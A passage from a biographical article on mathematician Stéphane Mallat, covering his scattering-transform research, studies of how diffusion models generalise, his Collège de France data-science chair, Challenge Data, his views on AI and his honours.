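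Mallat presents all this as personal testimony. He notes that the United States and Israel, which are good at turning research into companies, have no CIFRE doctorates. But these countries differ from France in many other ways, and he gives no figures on what became of CIFRE students. His explanation of why companies avoid academic consultants is more convincing, because it follows from the costs and subsidies he describes.

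### Return to research

Back at École Polytechnique, Mallat went through what he called a "dry spell". He did not want to repeat his earlier work, all his ideas seemed already explored, and at 45 he wondered whether he was too old to invent new mathematics. In 2008 he came across results by Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist in New York who had developed convolutional neural networks. Mallat knew image processing well enough to see "a genuine paradigm shift" in these results.

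A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then applies a simple non-linear operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the network's output is correct for most of the training examples. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position in an image, so each layer is a set of filters.

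Mallat noticed that the first layers of trained networks compute something like a wavelet transform, although nobody had designed them to. Neurophysiologists had found similar filters in the visual cortex and the inner ear. But it was unclear why the networks worked. In *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, Bruna and Mallat (2012) listed basic questions that engineers mostly answered by trial and error: why use several layers, how many, and with which filters? Mallat and Joan Bruna, a doctoral student who had already shared two patents with him in the Let It Wave years, built a network from fixed wavelets so that they could prove what it does.

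### Why Fourier magnitudes fail

A handwritten 3 is still a 3 if it is moved two pixels to the left or slanted a little, but either change alters many of its pixels. A classifier therefore needs a description that stays the same when the image shifts and changes only slightly when the image deforms slightly. The description should not ignore deformations altogether, because a deformation can turn a 1 into a 7.

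Shifting a signal doesn't change the magnitudes of its Fourier transform, because it changes how the waves line up but not the amount of each frequency. A small stretch, however, can change the magnitudes substantially. Andén and Mallat (2013) explain in *Deep Scattering Spectrum* that stretching a recording by a small proportion ε moves a component at frequency ω by about εω. A 1% stretch thus moves a 1,000 Hz component by 10 Hz but a 10,000 Hz component by 100 Hz. If each component occupies a band 20 Hz wide, the lower one still overlaps half of its old position, while the higher one no longer overlaps its old position at all. A program comparing the two spectra would treat the higher component as a different tone.

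Wavelets avoid this because their frequency bands widen in proportion to frequency. If each band is one eighth as wide as its centre frequency, the band at 1,000 Hz is 125 Hz wide and the one at 10,000 Hz is 1,250 Hz wide. The same stretch then moves each component by 8% of its band's width.

### The scattering transform

Wavelet coefficients are not yet invariant, because they move along with the signal. Averaging them over the whole signal would remove the position, but the average is always zero, since a wavelet's integral is zero. The scattering transform therefore takes absolute values before averaging. Write x ⋆ ψ₁ for the signal x filtered by a wavelet ψ₁, and φ for an averaging window. The first layer's output is

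S₁ = |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ

for wavelets of every scale and, in images, every direction. Averaging loses information about how |x ⋆ ψ₁| varies within the window. A second layer recovers much of it by applying wavelets again, before the averaging:

S₂ = ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ

A simple example shows why the second layer matters. Suppose the first wavelet and the absolute value turn one signal into 1, 1, 1, 1 and another into 2, 0, 2, 0. Both average 1, so the first layer's averages don't distinguish a steady signal from a pulsating one. The second layer can then take half the difference between the values in each neighbouring pair, as in the Haar transform. This gives 0, 0 for the first signal and 1, 1 for the second, so their averages now differ.

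One can add further layers in the same way, but they soon capture little of the signal's energy. On a standard collection of photographs, the outputs up to the third layer contained over 99% of the energy, and Bruna and Mallat used only two layers in their experiments. Bruna had also justified the choice of the absolute value by showing that it is essentially the only operation that preserves a signal's energy, never increases the distance between two signals, and gives the same result whether applied before or after a deformation.

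The main theorem comes from Mallat's theoretical paper on the method, *Group Invariant Scattering* (2011). Let a deformation move each point u of the signal by τ(u), let w be the width of the averaging window and m the number of layers. Apart from a term that is negligible for smooth deformations, the scattering coefficients then change by at most

C · m · ‖x‖ · (max |τ| / w + max |∇τ|)

where C is a constant. The first term in the brackets is the largest displacement relative to the window, so a shift much smaller than the window has little effect. The second measures how unevenly the points move. It is zero for a pure shift and 0.01 for a 1% stretch, whatever the frequency. No such bound holds for Fourier magnitudes.

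The result has the structure of a convolutional network, but its filters are fixed. Training changes only the classifier that receives the coefficients.

### Digits and textures

Bruna and Mallat tested two-layer scattering on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They compared it with Fourier magnitudes computed in small windows and with a convolutional network that learned all its filters. They tried two kinds of classifier for scattering and Fourier, and the table gives the better result.

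| Training images | Fourier magnitudes, error | Scattering, error | Learned network, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.35% | 4.7% | 7.18% |
| 5,000 | 2.2% | 1.03% | 1.52% |
| 10,000 | 1.65% | 0.88% | 0.85% |
| 60,000 | 0.8% | 0.43% | 0.53% |

With 300 training examples, scattering made about 250 fewer mistakes on the test images than a learned network. Scattering is built to ignore shifts and small distortions, which a learned network has to learn to ignore from examples. With all 60,000 examples, the difference was only ten images, but scattering's result was still a record for systems trained without artificially distorted copies of the digits.

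The second layer clearly improved the classification of textures. The dataset had photographs of 61 materials under varying light and from varying angles, with 46 training images of each. The error rate was 1% with the Fourier spectrum, 0.5% with one layer of scattering and 0.2% with two. The second layer can distinguish textures that look very different but have the same Fourier spectrum.

Andén and Mallat applied scattering to sound. Speech engineers already averaged spectra over bands that widen with frequency, but only in windows of about 25 milliseconds, because longer windows lost too much detail. Scattering recovers that detail, so the windows can be longer. In 2013 it gave the best results to date on standard tests of recognising musical genres and speech sounds. Mallat and his colleagues also used it to analyse fetal heart rates and to predict the energies of molecules.

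### Large image collections

Scattering suits digits and textures because most differences within a class come from shifts, small deformations and random variation. Two photographs of chairs may differ in design, viewpoint and background, and no small deformation turns one into the other. The first scattering network was too weak to classify such objects well. In *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014), Edouard Oyallon and Mallat added wavelets that also act across angles. The new network matched methods that learn features from unlabelled images, but networks trained on labelled images still performed better.

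The gap was much wider on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. By the usual measure, a program is correct if the right class is among its five best guesses. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues measured 65.3% for fixed scattering followed by a trained classifier (*Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, 2019). AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 started the boom in deep learning, scored 79.1%, and the much deeper ResNet-152 scored 94.1%. Even features designed by hand had reached 74.3% in 2011.

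The group, which included Tomás Angles and Mallat, wanted to know how little learning would close the gap with AlexNet. They added a single learned dictionary of 2,048 blocks between the scattering transform and the classifier. For scattering coefficients β and a dictionary D, the program looks for non-negative coefficients α that minimise

½‖Dα − β‖² + λ Σ α

This is close to basis pursuit, except that it allows some error in exchange for a sparser description. Twelve network layers compute this description. Each layer correlates the blocks with the part of β not yet described, much as matching pursuit does, and sets small values to zero. Training adjusts the dictionary to improve the classification.

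Accuracy rose to 81.0%, slightly above AlexNet's. Only about 4% of the coefficients in α were nonzero, and the approximation Dα differed from β by about half of β's size. Yet the classifier scored 79.3% with Dα, far better than with the original scattering coefficients. Since Dα contains no information not already in β, the dictionary must have helped by removing something, which Zarka and colleagues concluded was mostly clutter and variation within each class.

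The group proved that the twelve layers converge quickly to the right answer if the blocks are sufficiently different from one another, which requires a certain quantity to be below ½. The proof does not cover the trained network, where that quantity was about 60. The layers still converged in numerical tests, so the condition is stricter than necessary, but the proof does not explain why they converged. When the group also let training adjust a second set of weights, accuracy reached 83.7%, but the layers no longer computed a sparse representation, and the group could not describe mathematically what they computed instead.

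### Posts and honours

Mallat held the Schlumberger chair at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques, a research institute near Paris, in 2011–12. In 2012 he left École Polytechnique for the computer science department of the École normale supérieure in Paris, where he was a professor until 2017.

In 2002 Let It Wave won the research ministry's first national prize for creating an innovative company. It also won a European grand prize for information technology, in 2004 according to Mallat's CV and in 2005 according to Zoran. Mallat received a prize in 2004 as the most cited French researcher in computer science and engineering over the previous twenty years. In 2007 he was made a knight of the Légion d'honneur and received the EADS Grand Prize in information sciences from the French Academy of Sciences. The CNRS, the French national research organisation, dates the EADS prize to 1997,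 but the aerospace group EADS did not exist until 2000.

The European Research Council awarded him an advanced grant in 2012, which helped fund the work on scattering. The CNRS gave him its Innovation Medal in 2013, and the French Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 2014.

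## The Collège de France chair, from 2017: teaching, research and public views on AI

Mallat became a professor at the Collège de France in May 2017. The Collège enrols no students and awards no degrees. Its professors give free public lectures, which the Collège puts online. They also decide as an assembly which subjects should have a chair.

Computing came late to the Collège de France. In 2009 the Collège and Inria, the national institute for computing research, set up a computing chair with a new holder each year. A permanent chair, "Algorithms, machines and languages", followed in 2012 and went to Gérard Berry, who had been the first holder of the annual chair. The professors then wanted a chair devoted entirely to data analysis, the Collège explained when it announced Mallat's appointment (Collège de France, 2017).

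The chair's French title, *Sciences des données*, uses the plural "sciences". In the announcement, Mallat called the field an *auberge espagnole*, a "Spanish inn" where guests bring their own food. Statisticians, computer scientists, physicists, biologists and economists all model data, but in completely different ways. He thought mathematics should give them a common language.

### The curse of dimensionality

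Mallat gave his inaugural lecture on 11 January 2018 and published it that year as an 80-page book. In it, he asked under what conditions a program can learn from examples. A program that gives correct answers on its training examples is of little use unless it also generalizes, meaning that it gives correct answers on data it was not trained on.

The main obstacle is the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in the number of possible cases as the number of variables increases. If an answer depends on one variable and changes only gradually, ten examples spread evenly over the variable's range are enough to estimate it well everywhere. With two variables, the same spacing requires 100 examples, and with d variables it requires 10^d. Ten variables therefore require ten billion examples, and an image of a million pixels has a million variables.

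In *Sciences des données*, his summary of the first year's teaching, Mallat uses the simplest learning method to show why learning is hard with many variables. The method gives each new case the answer of the most similar example. If the answers to two cases never differ by more than the distance between the cases, the error is at most the distance to the nearest example. Guaranteeing an error below c therefore requires an example within distance c of every possible case, and the number of examples needed grows like c^(−d), where d is the number of variables. Mallat concludes that beyond about ten variables there are practically never enough examples for high accuracy.

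Yet neural networks classify images after training on about a million of them. The answers must therefore have much more structure than gradual change, and the networks must exploit it. In his second course, which Mallat (2022), in *Sciences des données*, summarised for the Collège's yearbook, he considered three kinds of structure:

- **Symmetry.** Some changes to the data, such as shifting a handwritten digit, leave the answer the same.
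- **Scale separation.** To calculate the force on one particle among d, physicists can often treat distant particles as groups, which get larger with distance. The number of groups grows only like log d. If each is twice as large as the last, about 20 groups cover a million particles.
- **Sparsity.** The answer may depend on a few characteristic patterns from a large dictionary.

The scattering transform has symmetry and scale separation built in, but trained networks learn structure that nobody specified. Mallat told his audience in 2019 that the known theorems covered only simplified cases, often far from the conditions in which people use networks. He said that understanding deep networks mathematically was still "essentially an open problem".

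### From predicting answers to modelling data

The 2020 course applied these ideas to convolutional networks. In the second lecture, Mallat presented a 1962 article by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who argued that complex systems of all kinds tend to be hierarchies whose parts interact weakly. In 2021, when the pandemic kept the public out of the lecture hall, Mallat returned to wavelets and sparse representations. He proved that three properties are equivalent: a signal is regular, a few numbers approximate it well, and its representation in a suitable basis is sparse.

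That course also exposed a weakness in the approach. Mallat (2024) explains in *Sciences des données* that the error bounds are too pessimistic because they allow for every possible input, while real data occupy a tiny part of the space. For instance, a grid of random pixels almost always looks like static rather than a face. Describing where the data lie requires a model of their probabilities.

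His courses have been about probability models ever since. His *Notes des Cours de Stéphane Mallat* lists courses on information and complexity in 2022, statistical physics in 2023, learning and random sampling in 2024, and generating data by "transport and denoising" in 2025. He gave no lectures in 2025–26.

### Do image generators copy?

Mallat also has a post at the Flatiron Institute in New York, the research division of the Simons Foundation. Two colleagues there, Zahra Kadkhodaie and Eero Simoncelli, worked with him and his former doctoral student Florentin Guth on diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators.

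A diffusion model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it until a picture appears. To train one, a program adds noise to real images and adjusts a network to recover the originals with the smallest possible squared error. The estimate with the smallest error is the average of all the images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability, so a perfect denoiser has to reflect how probable every image is.

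A single pixel is enough to show this. Suppose its true value is 0 or 10, equally often, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. A noisy reading of 6 comes from 10 with a probability of about 75%, so the best estimate is 7.5. The correction of +1.5 points towards the more probable value. In general, for a noisy image y and noise of standard deviation σ,

(best estimate − y)/σ² = ∇ log p_σ(y)

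where p_σ is the probability density of noisy images. The right-hand side, called the score, is the direction in which that density rises fastest. A generator moves in this direction step by step.

But a network learns only from its training images, and other researchers had found diffusion models reproducing theirs. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) investigated when this happens in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They reduced photographs of faces to 80 by 80 pixels and drew two sets with no image in common. They trained one network on each set, then used each network to generate a face from the same initial noise. They repeated this with sets ranging from a single face to 100,000.

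With up to 100 faces per set, each network memorized its training images and produced near-copies of them. With 1,000, the results still resembled a training face but were distorted in places. With 100,000, both networks produced nearly the same face, and it no longer resembled the images in either set. At that size, they also removed noise from new faces as effectively as from the faces they had trained on.

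Given the curse of dimensionality, 100,000 is a tiny number. With just ten levels of brightness, 6,400 pixels can form 10^6,400 different images. The networks must share a strong built-in preference, called an inductive bias. Their agreement alone does not prove that they are right, since two networks with the same bias could make the same mistake. The realistic faces suggest that the bias suits photographs, but the group also wanted to know what the bias was.

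### Bandlets again

The group found that the network treats each noisy image approximately as follows. It decomposes the image y in an orthonormal basis e₁, e₂, …, multiplies each coefficient by a factor λ_k, mostly between 0 and 1, and adds the results:

f(y) = Σ λ_k ⟨y, e_k⟩ e_k

For a coefficient whose true value is c, the ideal factor is c²/(c² + σ²). If σ is 1, this factor keeps 90% of a coefficient of 3 but only 20% of a coefficient of 0.5. The method works well if the representation is sparse, because the image is then concentrated in a few large coefficients, while the noise spreads evenly over all the coefficients.

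Engineers had long removed noise this way with wavelets, but in a fixed basis, whereas the network's basis changes with the image. Its functions oscillate along the contours and across the smooth regions, much like the bandlets that Mallat and Le Pennec had designed by hand, but with a more flexible geometry. The authors call this a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis.

They tested this explanation on artificial images. Theorists had already shown that bandlets are nearly optimal for images of smooth regions separated by smooth contours. On these images, the network's error shrank at about the best possible rate as the noise decreased.

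A more revealing test used pictures of a single disk. Five numbers describe each picture: two for the disk's position, one for its size and two for the brightness of the disk and background. When there is little noise, an ideal denoiser needs only five building blocks. The network used these but also others that oscillate along the disk's edge and in the background, so it let through noise it should have removed. The group also rearranged the pixels of every face in the same way. The network did substantially worse on these images, because the rearrangement breaks up the contours even though it destroys no information.

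The disks and the scrambled faces are the best evidence for the explanation, because the preference persists there even though it does harm. It must therefore come from the network and its training method rather than from the photographs. It is less clear how the preference arises. The authors suspect that the convolutions produce the oscillations and that the non-linear operations adapt them to the contours, but they don't define the bases mathematically.

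In the later paper *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) examined a network trained to remove noise from ImageNet photographs. For each image, they recorded the average output of each of the 512 filters in the network's middle block. Each image strongly activates only some of these filters, so the 512 averages are a sparse representation of it. Some filters respond to most images, while others respond to a few patterns, such as dog faces, a bird on a branch or a regular grid.

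The researchers generated new images with the same 512 averages as a given photograph to find out what these averages capture. They alternated between removing a little noise and adjusting the picture until its averages matched. The new images differed from the photograph but resembled it in layout and detail. When a program grouped photographs by their averages, those in each group looked alike, but the groups only partly matched the names of the objects shown. The network had thus learned a good deal about what images contain without being trained on labels.

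This is a first look at what the deep layers of networks do, which has puzzled Mallat for years. He told CNRS News in September 2025 that these layers seem to use very rich and specialised "mathematical dictionaries", whose properties scientists still understand poorly.

### Challenge Data and MathAData

Mallat and his team at the École normale supérieure also run Challenge Data, an online competition platform open to everyone. Companies, hospitals and laboratories supply practical problems with real data. Participants train a program on examples with known answers, then submit its predictions for other cases, which the site scores and ranks. New test data in June show whether the leading programs generalize. The competitions close in December, and the winners receive their prizes at Mallat's course the following winter.

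The platform had attracted more than 2,500 participants by December 2017. The first course had thirteen challenges and the 2020 course had seventeen. Participants have had to detect breast cancer metastases in images of lymph nodes, predict how long a Paris fire engine will take to arrive, and tell ten species of toothed whales and dolphins apart by their calls. Another challenge was to find the minimum number of moves needed to solve a small Rubik's cube. The early organisers included Zarka, Thiry and Angles, who were then working with Mallat on the ImageNet study. The 2025 season continued into 2026, according to the Institut Louis Bachelier, a research network in economics and finance.

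In the MathAData programme, secondary school pupils learn mathematics by solving practical AI problems. Mallat told CNRS News that pupils are much more motivated when they understand that mathematics lies behind major issues and the tools they use every day.

### Views on AI

Mallat's public comments on AI mostly concern how well people understand it, in two senses, the first of which is scientific. In the 2017 announcement he wrote that mathematics is important for guaranteeing reliable results, especially in critical uses like medicine and driverless cars. A low average error is not enough for these uses if the program occasionally does something absurd. His own results do not yet provide such guarantees. The diffusion study, for example, shows by experiment that networks generalize, but it sets no limit on the error for a particular new image. In its presentation of the chair, the Collège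 de France acknowledges that the performance of learning algorithms "is progressing much faster than our mastery of their mathematical properties".

The other sense is public understanding. Mallat wrote in 2017 that AI would probably have a growing effect on industry, medicine and parts of economic and social life, so people well outside science needed to think about it. By September 2025 he was more specific about the dangers, telling CNRS News that AI brings remarkable advances, for example in medicine, but also risks to privacy and from its possible military use. He considered it crucial to control and regulate AI, though he did not propose particular rules or think governments alone were responsible. He said everyone will have to adapt, which requires understanding AI rather than "mythologizing it", and gave this as his reason for creating MathAData.

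On 10 September 2026 he published a short book for general readers, *Mathématiques de l'Intelligence pas si Artificielle* ("Mathematics of Not-So-Artificial Intelligence"). He had used a similar title for a public dialogue with the computer scientist Taraneh Sayadi, announced for March 2026 in Paris. According to CNRS Editions (2026), the book presents AI as the outcome of a long effort to understand information, knowledge and intelligence. In this account, AI probably marks a break in how people do things, but its ideas continue earlier work in mathematics and physics.

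Mallat tells this history through his own career, from Bajcsy's laboratory and early, rule-based AI to wavelets, Let It Wave and neural networks. He ends with a plea for teaching. In a review for the website Littéramath, FA (2026) recommended the book to readers from secondary school upwards and complained only that it might be too short.

### Honours

Mallat became a member of the US National Academy of Engineering in 2017 and also belongs to the French Academy of Technologies. The Prairie Institute, a Paris centre for AI research, gives 2017 as the year he received the IEEE's Gauss prize for contributions to education. In 2023 he received the Milner Award, the Royal Society's prize for European computer scientists, and in 2024 he became an Officer of the Legion of Honour.

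The IEEE seems to have honoured the lasting influence of his work twice. The Prairie Institute lists a 2015 award for a paper, and the CNRS's *Stéphane Mallat* (2025) lists a 2024 award for impact over 20 years.

In September 2025 the CNRS announced that Mallat would receive its Gold Medal, one of the highest scientific awards in France, with €50,000 from the CNRS Foundation. The ceremony was set for 17 December in Paris. He is the sixth mathematician to win the medal since its creation in 1954, as the Fondation Sciences Mathématiques de Paris noted in *Stéphane Mallat, gold medal of the CNRS*. He is also the fifth Collège de France professor to win it since 2020.
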